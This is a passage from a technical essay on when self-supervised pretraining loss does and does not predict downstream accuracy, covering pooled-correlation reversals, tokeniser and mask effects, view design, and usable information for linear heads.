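| Dataset B | 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 | 75, 79, 83 | −1 |
| All six | | | +0.84 |

Within each dataset, accuracy rises by four points for every 0.2 reduction in loss. Across all six encoders, however, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy is +0.54, and a straight line fitted to the pooled points rises by 6.8 points of accuracy for each unit of extra loss. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which arises here because dataset B has a target that is harder to predict but also happens to suit the task better. Pooling can also produce a strong correlation in the expected direction even when loss and accuracy are unrelated within each group.

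A similar reversal occurs in real data from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). Its twelve language models combine two architectures (Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model), two sizes (roughly 370 and 420 million parameters) and three training corpora. Each model has an average loss over the same five validation corpora and an average loss on five sets of test questions. Because both numbers are losses, a positive correlation means that lower validation loss goes with better performance. Calculated from these averages, the correlation is 0.53 for the four models trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational content), 0.97 for the four trained on an uncopyrighted version of the Pile, and 0.94 for the four trained on C4, another web corpus. Across all twelve models, it is −0.30.

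Four models per corpus are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but the choice of corpus clearly affects task loss. Two of the Llama models have the same average validation loss, 3.58, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a task loss of 4.04 and the one trained on C4 has a task loss of 4.78.

### A brain-recording study with three sets of targets

Sometimes the losses can't be compared at all, because the encoders are predicting different targets. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes encoders for EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. A separate network, the tokeniser, first assigns a discrete code to each short patch of the recording. The encoder then receives half of the patches and predicts the codes of the rest. The team assembled three collections of recordings, called Quark, Atom and Molecule, and trained a new tokeniser for each, which stayed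 frozen while the encoder trained.

The codes are fixed within a collection but mean different things in different collections. The tokenisers also had different amounts of training. Atom's came from epoch 16 of a planned 40, and Molecule's came from epoch 39.

Between two checkpoints, the loss of a 46-million-parameter encoder on Atom fell from 6.214 to 6.079, and the loss of a 6-million-parameter encoder on Molecule fell from 8.322 to 7.949. The gap of nearly two units between the encoders does not show that the Atom encoder is better, because some of it may only reflect how evenly each tokeniser uses its codes. A tokeniser that gave every patch the same code, for example, would let any encoder reach a loss of zero. Comparing checkpoints within one of these runs is fair, and such comparisons showed that downstream scores could fall while the loss was still falling.

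A partial correction that needs little compute would be to subtract the encoder's loss from the entropy of the code frequencies. That entropy is the loss of a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequencies. The difference is easier to interpret than the raw loss, but it still depends on how predictable the codes are from the rest of the recording, which can differ between collections.

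### Partial remedies

Measuring loss in bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenisers. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 3.2 bits per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 3.8. The first has the lower loss per token, but it needs 800 bits for the whole text, or 0.80 bits per byte, while the second needs 760 bits, or 0.76 per byte. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this unit and found that changing the tokeniser had only a minor effect on the relation between validation loss and task loss.

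Loss per byte can be compared across tokenisers for next-token prediction because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text. Masked losses don't combine in this way, and changing the tokeniser also changes which stretches of text are hidden. Loss per byte also doesn't correct for differences between corpora, since a byte of computer code may be easier to predict than a byte of conversation.

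Excess loss subtracts H(S|X) from the loss, but it requires data whose entropy is known, such as the text that Liu and colleagues generated. Suppose that the lowest possible losses for the invented datasets A and B are 1.5 and 3.5. Both sets of encoders then have excess losses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The pooled correlation changes from +0.84 to −0.40, which has the right sign but is far from the −1 within each dataset. B's encoders are still 15 points more accurate than A's at the same excess loss, because subtracting H(S|X) doesn't correct for differences in I(X;T) or the redundancy gap.

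For natural text, researchers can estimate a floor by training models of many sizes and extrapolating. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates a floor of 1.35 for one corpus, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. A model with a loss of 2.0 on that corpus could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 above the floor.

Scoring every encoder on the same held-out set, with the same masking and tokenisation, gives them all the same target entropies. Qin and colleagues scored all their models on the same 5 million held-out documents. They varied the model size from 14 to 600 million parameters and the amount of training text, and in some runs they repeated the text or added paraphrases of it. When they plotted average accuracy on five language tests against validation loss, all the runs fell on a single curve. This is good evidence that the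 loss helps predict downstream accuracy when the source corpus stays the same, even if the training text differs somewhat.

Loss on a shared validation set is weaker evidence for comparing pretraining corpora. The twelve models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues shared their validation sets, yet when the results were pooled, lower loss went with worse downstream performance. A shared set favours encoders trained on similar data, and that similarity may have little to do with the downstream task. Computing the self-supervised loss on the task's own unlabelled inputs would at least measure loss and task performance on the same distribution.

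### Loss-to-loss curves

Another approach is to accept that the corpus matters and fit a separate curve for each one. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 language models on each of six corpora, which ranged from web text to pure computer code. For each corpus, they found that the training loss L predicts the loss on another dataset or task through a shifted power law:

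$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L - E)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

E is the estimated floor of the training loss, and E<sub>task</sub> is the task loss that models trained on this corpus would approach with unlimited size and data. K and κ are fitted. When κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. When κ is above 1, each further reduction in the training loss brings a smaller gain on the task, and when κ is below 1, the gains grow. Most of the downstream tasks had a κ below 1.

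These curves can predict results for models trained on a new corpus, and they show how much error an uncontrolled corpus can introduce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the loss of a 3.3-billion-parameter model, trained on a new corpus, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they assumed the loss would be the same as for a model trained on the old corpus, the average error was 9.2%. When they fitted a curve with eight small models trained on the new corpus, the error fell to 1.6%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 24.8% to 10.2%.

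Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which settings move the curve, comparing models that differed in one respect. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly. Architecture had a limited effect, while model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost none. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to a similar loss will perform similarly on the tasks. In their table, though, the larger Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both reached a loss of 2.90 on that corpus but had average task losses of 3.88 and 4.04. That difference of 0.16 is much smaller than the 0.74 between the two Llama models trained on different corpora.

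The curves leave several things uncontrolled. They depend on the estimated floors, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call "fundamentally difficult" to estimate and suspect of causing many of their poor fits. A curve can also fit the task loss well when accuracy never beats chance, as happened with one Mamba model on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. In both studies, the task loss is the model's own log loss on the correct answer, with no new head or training on labelled data. The tasks are therefore much closer to pretraining than sentiment classification with a linear probe is, which makes a link between the two losses less surprising.

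### A checklist for a sound test

- Change one factor at a time. The three encoder sizes that the LaBraM team trained on Atom share a batch size, a peak learning rate and a number of epochs, so they make a fairly clean comparison, although larger encoders also give the head a longer vector. On Quark, the batch size falls from 2,048 for the smallest encoder to 96 for the third size, which means about 21 times as many updates over the same number of epochs. The team's experiments with 10%, 20% and 50% of the data have a related problem, because more data also meant more updates.

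- Report correlations within groups. The encoders in a group should share a corpus, tokeniser, masking or augmentation procedure, and loss settings. The tasks, the labels and the type of head should be the same for all of them. A pooled correlation is only useful next to the correlations within groups.

- Count runs, not checkpoints. Loss and accuracy both tend to improve during training, so fifty checkpoints from one run can show a nearly perfect correlation simply because both quantities change with time. To get an honest margin of error, researchers can resample whole runs, as Qin and colleagues did when fitting their scaling law. Checkpoints from the middle of a run also have a higher learning rate than finished models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only finished runs for this reason, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints because they couldn't afford to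 train thousands of separate models.

- Include enough spread in the loss. Suppose that accuracy rises by 20 points for each unit of loss removed, as in the invented datasets, and that random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point. If two encoders' losses differ by 0.2, the better one wins more than 99% of the time. If they differ by 0.02, it wins only about 61% of the time, and a researcher would need about 34 runs of each to raise that to 95%. The spread should come from encoders that someone might actually use, unlike the most heavily pruned versions of BERT in Gordon and colleagues' experiment.

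- Repeat the pretraining with different seeds, as well as the training of the head. The LaBraM team averaged over three seeds, but these changed only the data split and the downstream training. The team also chose the downstream settings by the test scores of one seed. A separate validation set is safer, because choosing on test data can inflate the scores of some encoders more than others.

### What a fair test can show

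Without these controls, a result can't be evidence for or against the argument from the bound, because an encoder with a lower loss and a smaller C may have a worse guarantee. But holding C fixed doesn't ensure that an encoder with a lower loss performs better. The four encoders in the nine-bit example share every constant, so comparing them is fair, yet the one with the lowest loss doesn't have the most accurate head.

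## How masks and augmentations decide what the loss rewards

In the nine-bit example, each of the eight nuisance bits counted towards the loss as much as the label did, because both views contained all nine. With real data, the engineer who designs the mask or the augmentation decides what the input and the training target have in common. The chain rule for mutual information splits this common part in two:

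$$I(X;S) = \underbrace{I(X;T) - I(X;T|S)}_{\text{task information in both}} + \underbrace{I(X;S|T)}_{\text{everything else they share}}$$

An encoder can bring a log loss at most I(X;S) below H(S), and a bit from either part lowers the loss equally. If the views share too little, the redundancy gap widens and pretraining does not reward the encoder for keeping some of the task information. If they share too much, an encoder with limited capacity or training can therefore learn mostly nuisance detail and still reach a low loss.

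### Performance peaks at a moderate overlap

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose a rule that they call InfoMin: good views share the information that the task needs and nothing else. If W is the original example, the best pair of views minimises I(X;S) subject to

$$I(X;T) = I(S;T) = I(W;T)$$

Their proof assumes that the encoder keeps everything the views share and discards the rest.

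To test the rule, they cut two 64-pixel-square patches from the same high-resolution photograph and varied the diagonal offset between them from 64 pixels, where the patches touch at a corner, to 384. They pretrained a contrastive encoder at each distance and then trained linear probes on two sets of small photographs, STL-10 and CIFAR-10. As the distance grew, the estimated information shared by the patches fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at 128 pixels and then dropped. Varying the strength of colour distortion and cropping on ImageNet produced the same rise and fall in accuracy. When they made views by splitting an image's colour channels, accuracy kept rising as the shared information fell, so they saw only one side of the curve. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) also reports a parabolic relationship.

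These plots estimate shared information as log N − L, where L is the InfoNCE loss. Tian and colleagues changed only the views within each plot, so the horizontal axis is the loss reversed. As the loss falls, the views produce better encoders up to the peak and worse ones beyond it. Choosing augmentations by the lowest loss would lead to two nearly identical views.

A second experiment shows how excess overlap affects an encoder. Tian and colleagues made videos of a handwritten digit moving over a background photograph. One view was a series of early frames, and the other was a later frame that shared only chosen factors with the early ones. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained linear heads for three tasks.

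| Factors that the views share | Digit error | Background error | Digit location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of 90%. Adding the background to the shared factors therefore removed almost all the digit information that a linear head could use, even though the target still showed the digit and the redundancy gap was zero. If every candidate has a different background, the background alone identifies the true match, and the contrastive loss can approach zero without any information about the digit. Predictions of position also got worse when the views shared the digit, although neither factor was a nuisance for its own task.

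### Information found in only one view

InfoMin depends on knowing the task. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, examine what happens when the encoder has to serve tasks that nobody had in mind. They call a representation sufficient if it holds everything X reveals about S, and minimal if no other sufficient representation holds less about X. A minimal sufficient representation is usually assumed to contain only what the views share. Their first theorem states that, in this case,

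$$I(Z_{\min};T) = I(X;T) - I(X;T|S)$$

Tsai and colleagues proved that a sufficient encoder loses at most the redundancy gap, and that a minimal sufficient encoder loses all of it. For example, if one view is a video and the other is its soundtrack, the information they share may identify the speaker but not an object's path across the screen.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues added a loss term that trains the representation to reconstruct its own input. When SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, was pretrained on CIFAR-10, the extra term barely changed linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (from 85.76% to 85.78%), but raised it from 42.8% to 54.2% on a flower dataset and from 29.5% to 33.7% on a texture dataset. The gains were much smaller after pretraining on ImageNet, where accuracy on the flower dataset rose by one point. Giving the extra term too much weight lowered accuracy again.

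Extending training from 100 to 600 epochs also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered average accuracy on the transfer datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder approaching a minimal representation, although they plot accuracy against epochs, not loss.

It is harder to establish whether real encoders are minimal, because a contrastive loss doesn't penalise extra information. Wang and colleagues infer that they are because explicitly penalising view-specific information changed accuracy little. But they chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the pretraining dataset, so it may have been too weak to remove much. The reconstruction results are better evidence that the original encoders lacked something useful, at least in a form that a linear head could use.

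### When masked prediction barely registers a hidden mode

With masked prediction, too much visible context can make the loss insensitive to a large error. Suppose half of a corpus is computer code and half is prose, and a model has learned both perfectly but treats code as only 40% of the data. With every token hidden, this mistake adds 0.029 bits per passage to the loss. If the visible tokens favour the correct type by 999 to 1, it adds only about 0.00012 bits, because the model's estimate of the overall proportions then hardly affects its predictions.

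Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, call this mode blindness. They consider data with two separate modes and a model that has the right distribution within each mode but may have the wrong proportions. The loss scores all the hidden tokens jointly, and a single joint distribution generates all the model's predictions. Let w be the true share of the first mode, λ the model's share, and β the true probability of the first mode given the visible tokens. Then

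$$c_1\,\mathrm{kl}(w\|\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\beta(1-\beta)] \;\leq\; \text{excess loss} \;\leq\; c_2\,\mathrm{kl}(w\|\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\beta(1-\beta)]$$

Here kl is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, the average is over passages and masks, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on the allowed range of proportions. The factor β(1−β) is largest when the visible tokens leave the mode most uncertain and zero when they determine it.

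Cai and Shi add a "mode-pinning" assumption to find out how fast the excess vanishes. Under this assumption, each mode makes up at least a fixed share of the data, and given any sufficiently large set of v visible tokens, the probability of the wrong mode is exponentially small in v, except in exponentially rare cases. If the mask always leaves at least v tokens visible, the excess loss from a substantial error in the proportions is then at most a constant times e<sup>−cv</sup>, for some positive c.

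The mask schedule, meaning how often training uses each mask, can restore the signal. In a simulation with 63-symbol sequences and a mask that left 31 symbols visible, Cai and Shi predicted that gradient descent would need 1.11 billion steps to halve an error in the proportions. None of their runs halved it within 100,000 steps. When one mask in ten left only a single symbol visible, the prediction dropped to 770 steps, and gradient descent took 776. Hiding the whole sequence some of the time gives a stronger guarantee, which covers any error in the joint distribution, not only in the proportions. But that guarantee doesn't extend to losses that score each token separately, as BERT's does.

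This error has limited consequences for an encoder's downstream performance. An encoder could be wrong about how common each mode is and still tell code from prose in every passage, and a head trained on labels would learn the proportions of its own classes. Still, the theorem shows that a model can have a tiny excess loss and a large error about the data, and that the mask determines how small that excess loss is.

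### When interpolation is enough

A mask can also fail by leaving the hidden content too easy to guess. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, study this for I-JEPA, which predicts the representation of hidden image patches from the visible ones. Let x<sub>C</sub> be the visible patches, f the encoder and t the target, which comes from a moving average of the encoder. With a squared loss and the best possible predictor,

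$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid f(x_C)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[t \mid x_C]$$

The two sides are equal when f keeps everything in the visible patches that helps to predict the average target, and keeping more does not lower the loss. If smooth interpolation from neighbouring patches predicts t almost as well as the best prediction from x<sub>C</sub>, an encoder that does little more than interpolate is close to optimal. Because the target comes from a copy of the same encoder, training can also make the target simpler, which sustains the shortcut.

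Xie and Alanwar pretrained small vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using masks that hid the same number of patches in different arrangements. Linear probes reached 64.3% accuracy with four blocks, but only 40.8% with randomly scattered patches and 40.3% with horizontal strips one patch tall, even though the strips are contiguous like the blocks. The strips are easy to interpolate across because every hidden patch has visible neighbours above or below. Standard inpainting algorithms, which don't model objects, also restored the strips and scattered patches more accurately than the blocks.

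Replacing the moving target with a frozen, already trained encoder nearly removed the difference between random and block masks. On the same type of hardware, random masks scored 42.1% and block masks 61.2% with the moving target, compared with 67.3% and 68.8% with the frozen one. This supports the explanation that the shortcut works through the target, though the comparison used only one frozen encoder and two seeds per mask.

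Hiding larger regions helps only up to a point. Masks built from quadrants of the image scored 57.0%, compared with 64.3% for four blocks, because too few hidden patches had a visible patch nearby. With the block masks of V-JEPA, the video version, revealing 100 of the hidden tokens inside the blocks raised accuracy on an action-recognition test from 36.0% to 48.7%. The explanation that hidden patches need visible ones nearby failed on audio spectrograms, so it isn't yet a general rule for designing masks.

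Information can become hard to read from an encoder's representations even when both views share it. Kakati (2026), in *Shared Is Not Enough*, simulated images in which the shape of each pattern was known and identical in both views. With I-JEPA's usual narrow predictor, the small network that guesses the hidden representations, a probe's score for shape was about 40% of its score with SimCLR. Widening the predictor to match the encoder raised I-JEPA's score above SimCLR's with every seed. I-JEPA's median score also rose when the second view had a newly drawn shape, though it should have fallen if pretraining simply kept what the views share. An untrained encoder scored higher than all the trained ones, so Kakati couldn't tell whether training had removed the shape information or only made it harder to read.

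### Predicting a passage from itself or from its neighbours

Some search systems turn each passage of text into one vector and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common pretraining method is reconstruction, in which a small decoder receives the vector and a heavily masked copy of the passage and must restore the missing tokens. *xPRT* (Khanna, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares reconstruction with using the vector to predict a related passage from the same document.

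In their model, a passage consists of a subject Y, which all passages in the document share, and details D, which are specific to the passage. Y and D are independent, and each is equally likely to take any of m values. The vector Z can hold at most B bits, with B no larger than log₂ m. The masked copy shows the subject with probability a and the details with probability b. Compared with a decoder that sees only the copy, an encoder that stores the two separately lowers the loss by

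$$\begin{aligned} \text{within a passage:}\quad & (1-a)\,I(Z;Y) + (1-b)\,I(Z;D) \\ \text{across passages:}\quad & (1-a)\,I(Z;Y) \end{aligned}$$

Words about the subject tend to recur within a passage, so the copy shows the subject more often than the details, and a is larger than b. The best separate code for reconstruction then uses all its capacity for the details.

An encoder that can combine the subject Y and the detail D does better still by storing their sum, (Y + D) mod m. The sum is useful unless the copy shows both parts, because anyone who has the sum and one part can work out the other. But the sum alone carries no information about the subject. The table gives an invented case with 16 subjects, 16 possible details, a vector of 4 bits, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5.

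| What Z stores | Loss within a passage (bits) | Loss across passages (bits) | I(Z;Y) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| The details | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| The sum | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0 |

The only useful encoder has the highest reconstruction loss. Searching with the sum would return random results, even though its loss is within 0.4 bits of zero. The excess-loss bound doesn't apply here because the decoder receives the masked copy as well as the vector. If it did apply, the bound would guarantee that the vector carries at least 3.6 bits about the subject, since the redundancy gap is zero. A low loss shows only that the vector and the masked copy are informative together, and the search engine receives just the vector.

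The theorem about prediction across passages assumes that related passages share only their subject. Menus and legal notices repeated across web pages would violate this assumption. Khanna and colleagues therefore select passages that are typical of their document and pair them with closely related ones. Starting from BERT, their method scored 29.2 on ten retrieval tasks, compared with 20.7 for the strongest rival. The score measures how high relevant documents rank among the top ten results.

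The experiments support the choice of pairs more than they support the theorem. Removing the cross-passage prediction term lowered performance by only 0.75 points. Also replacing the chosen partner with a random passage from the same document lowered it by 9.3 points, so most of the gain came from a contrastive loss on well-matched pairs. Removing a term that predicts a passage from its own vector lowered performance by 4.4 points, so within-passage training was still useful as part of the mixture.

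### How better views make the loss more informative

These failures depend on particular masks and views, and changing them can make the loss a better guide. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, prove this for a linear network that compresses each input to a single number. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data, r the direction that the network keeps and ρ the fraction of coordinates that the mask hides. The parts of the two losses that reward a choice of direction are proportional to

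$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\,r^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\,r$$

Without a mask, the loss rewards the network most for keeping the directions with the most variance. Masking removes the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ, so the loss rewards only correlations between coordinates. For example, suppose two measurements each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, while a third is independent noise with variance 10. In unmasked reconstruction, the reward is 10 for keeping the noise and 3 for keeping the direction the first two measurements share. In masked prediction, these rewards become 0 and ρ(1−ρ).

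The proof assumes one shared signal and independent noise whose strength differs between coordinates. With enough examples per coordinate, masked training recovers part of the signal. Unmasked training, which is equivalent to principal component analysis, fails if some coordinates are noisy enough, no matter how many examples there are per coordinate. Medina Moreira and colleagues predict no advantage from masking when the noise is equally strong in every coordinate. They also find that using more masks per example can reduce the number of examples needed.

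Augmentation can also remove nuisance information. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) notes that under weak augmentation, a model can satisfy the objective using only low-level image statistics, so views need to differ in those statistics. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) crops views that only partly overlap and then masks some of them. Tian and colleagues reached 70.1% on ImageNet with stronger augmentations, compared with 67.5% for MoCo v2, another contrastive method trained for the same 200 epochs.

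The nine-bit example shows why this can make the loss more informative. Suppose an augmentation redraws seven of the eight nuisance bits in the second view, so that the two views share only the label and one nuisance bit. The loss then has to fall more than 1 bit below H(S), rather than more than 8, before it guarantees any information about the label. If encoders learn the shared bits in random order, the first bit learned is the label half the time instead of one time in nine.

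It is hard to know which parts to redraw, since another task may need them. When Tian and colleagues trained a network to create views without labels, it usually removed too much, and results varied widely between runs. The views it created from red, green and blue channels gave 82.4% on STL-10, against 81.5% for the original channels. Adding 5,000 labelled images to guide the choice of views raised the score to 86.0%.

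A better augmentation can also raise the loss. In the modified nine-bit example, the seven redrawn bits are unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss rises from 0 to 7 bits. A perfect encoder under the new augmentation retains the label and has a loss of 7 bits, while encoder A had a loss of 1 bit under the old augmentation but retained no information about the label.

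## Why a small head may miss information the encoder holds

A well-chosen mask or augmentation makes a low loss better evidence that Z contains the information needed to predict the label, but the head still has to extract it. The excess-loss bound applies to the best possible head, with no limit on its size or on the number of labeled examples used to train it. Engineers more often train a single linear layer on a few thousand examples.

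### What mutual information implies for an unlimited head

Suppose the label T has K classes. The best possible head picks the most probable class for each value of Z, and e is its error rate. Fano's inequality limits how small e can be:

$$H(T|Z) \;\leq\; h(e) + e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. To find the label from Z and the head's answer, we need to know whether the answer is right, which takes at most h(e) bits. In the fraction e of cases where it is wrong, we also need to know which of the other K − 1 classes is correct. In the other direction, e is at most half of H(T|Z), which is the inequality we used earlier to convert excess loss into an error rate.

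For two equally common classes, H(T|Z) is 1 − I(Z;T), which gives these limits:

| I(Z;T) (bits) | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error of the best head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Some representations reach these limits. If Z is the label flipped at random in 11% of cases, it holds 0.5 bits and the error is 11%. Encoder D in the nine-bit example, which kept the label in half of all records, also held 0.5 bits, but its error was 25%. An encoder that kept the label in 70% of records would hold 0.7 bits and have an error of 15%. Both figures are higher than for the randomly flipped label, so even with an unlimited head, a representation with more information can have a higher error.

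The lower limit on the error applies to every head, but the upper limit applies only to the best head, so a linear head can do far worse.

### One bit that a linear head cannot use

Let a be a fair coin flip that is independent of T, and let b = a XOR T, which is 1 when a and T differ. The representation is Z = (a, b). Neither bit alone helps predict T, but together they determine it, so I(Z;T) is 1 bit.

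A logistic head computes a score, s = w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it into a probability that T is 1. Because the score is linear,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

T is 0 for the two inputs on the left and 1 for the two on the right. The head therefore can't raise its average score for one class without raising it equally for the other. Since log loss is convex in the score, the head's loss is lowest when it scores every input zero. It then predicts 50% for every input, with a loss of 1 bit, the same as if it had ignored Z.

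A linear threshold does better on accuracy. Predicting T = 1 whenever a or b is 1 is right in three of the four cases, and no straight line gets all four right. The two results are compatible because log loss penalises confident mistakes. With both weights set to 2 and a constant of −1, the logistic head makes the same three correct predictions, but it gives 95% probability to the wrong answer in the fourth case, and its average loss is 1.44 bits.

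A logistic head can predict T if it also receives the product ab, because T = a + b − 2ab. Replacing b with a XOR b also works, since it turns Z into (a, T). That map is invertible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it raises what a logistic head can extract from 0 bits to 1. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia's *Learning Representations* (2025) describe this as a general problem for explanations based on mutual information, since all invertible encoders preserve the same information but may differ greatly in usefulness.

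The bad encoding can occur even with a perfect pretraining loss. Suppose the input and the training target both consist of a and a XOR T, and the output layer predicts each bit of the target with its own logistic unit. An encoder that copies its input can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. The redundancy gap is then zero and Z holds the whole label, yet a logistic head extracts no information about T. Liu and colleagues give a related construction for language that uses a look-up table model.

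### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of heads:

$$H_V(T|Z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f_Z(T)\right], \qquad I_V(Z \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T|Z)$$

Here f<sub>Z</sub>(T) is the probability that head f gives to the correct label after receiving Z, and H<sub>V</sub>(T) is the lowest loss that any head in the family V achieves without Z. The family must include heads that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every function. It is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, if V contains linear predictions of a numerical label with Gaussian errors of a fixed size.

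Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text but is almost useless to a language model until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because a feature only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding contains a lot of information but little of it is usable.

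If the family includes every constant prediction, the lowest log loss that it can reach on the task splits into three parts:

$$H_V(T|Z) = H(T|X) + I(X;T|Z) + \big[I(Z;T) - I_V(Z \to T)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that no encoder could remove. The second is the label information that the encoder lost, which the excess-loss bound limits. The bracketed term is the label information that Z holds but these heads can't extract, and the excess-loss bound doesn't limit it. An engineer using a linear probe therefore needs to know whether a lower pretraining loss means a higher I<sub>V</sub>(Z→T).

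The pretraining loss does say something about usable information, but about the training target rather than the label. If the output layer belongs to a family U, its loss is at least H<sub>U</sub>(S|Z), so

$$I_U(Z \to S) \;\geq\; H_U(S) - L$$

With a linear output layer, a low loss therefore means that a linear function of Z can predict S well. In the XOR example, a linear function of Z can predict both bits of S, but the linear head fails to predict T because T is a nonlinear function of those bits.

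Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information. Suppose every log-probability lies between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of an estimate from n labelled examples is then at most 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) plus a term for the complexity of the family. For B = 5 nats and a million examples, the first term is 0.027 nats at 95% confidence. McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't apply, because it concerns information available to any observer. But the estimate requires labels, so it can't replace the pretraining loss when there are none.

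*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction to whole datasets. Among all programs that run within a time limit, it selects the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which such an observer can't distinguish from noise. A secure pseudorandom generator produces data with nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though the generator is a short program.

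For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. That area can be large even when the final loss is high. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with the final board position placed either before or after the moves. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and placing the position first produced higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. They report that reordering data can improve performance on new tasks despite a worse training loss. They also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it.

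### Experiments that separate information from usefulness

The clearest experiments on this point are in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019), which cut MNIST images of handwritten digits in half and trained contrastive encoders to match the top half with the bottom half. A linear classifier was then used to identify the digit from the encoder's representation of the top half. When given the raw pixels of that half instead, a linear classifier was right about 85% of the time.

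One experiment used encoders that were invertible by design, so training couldn't change the true mutual information between the two representations. The estimated mutual information still rose during training, and so did linear accuracy, with both InfoNCE and another lower bound, NWJ. This is evidence against mutual information as the explanation for the gain in accuracy, but it supports using the loss as a guide to downstream performance. The scoring function was bilinear, so the loss measured how well a simple function of the representations could match the two halves of each input. That is closer to measuring usable information than total information. The British Columbia slides suggest the same explanation, that the InfoNCE bound depends on the linear geometry the head will use.

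Tschannen and colleagues also trained an encoder of the same invertible design to make a linear classifier fail. For every ten updates of the classifier, one update of the encoder pushed the classifier's predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten digits. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output did much worse than one trained on pixels, although the encoder had lost no information. They point out that a lossless compression format such as PNG would probably also make linear classification harder.

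Another experiment used a network that could be invertible or non-invertible, and added the same random noise to both halves of the image. The network started close to the identity function, which preserves all the shared information, including the noise. During contrastive training, it became steadily harder to invert while linear accuracy rose. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that these losses favour encoders that suppress much of the noise, even though keeping it would preserve more mutual information.

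When the scoring function changed, lower loss went with lower accuracy. A small neural network that received both representations together reached a higher NWJ bound, and so a lower loss, than a bilinear function did. But its encoder barely beat raw pixels, while the bilinear function gave the best encoder. This may be because a powerful scoring function can use information that is poorly organized in the representation, so the encoder doesn't have to organize it well. Losses can therefore be compared fairly only between models that share the same data and the same output layer or scoring function.

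Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to the same loss, with the scoring function held fixed, and the convolutional encoder was clearly more accurate with a linear head. Both architectures reached about 94% accuracy when fully trained with labels, so capacity alone doesn't explain the difference.

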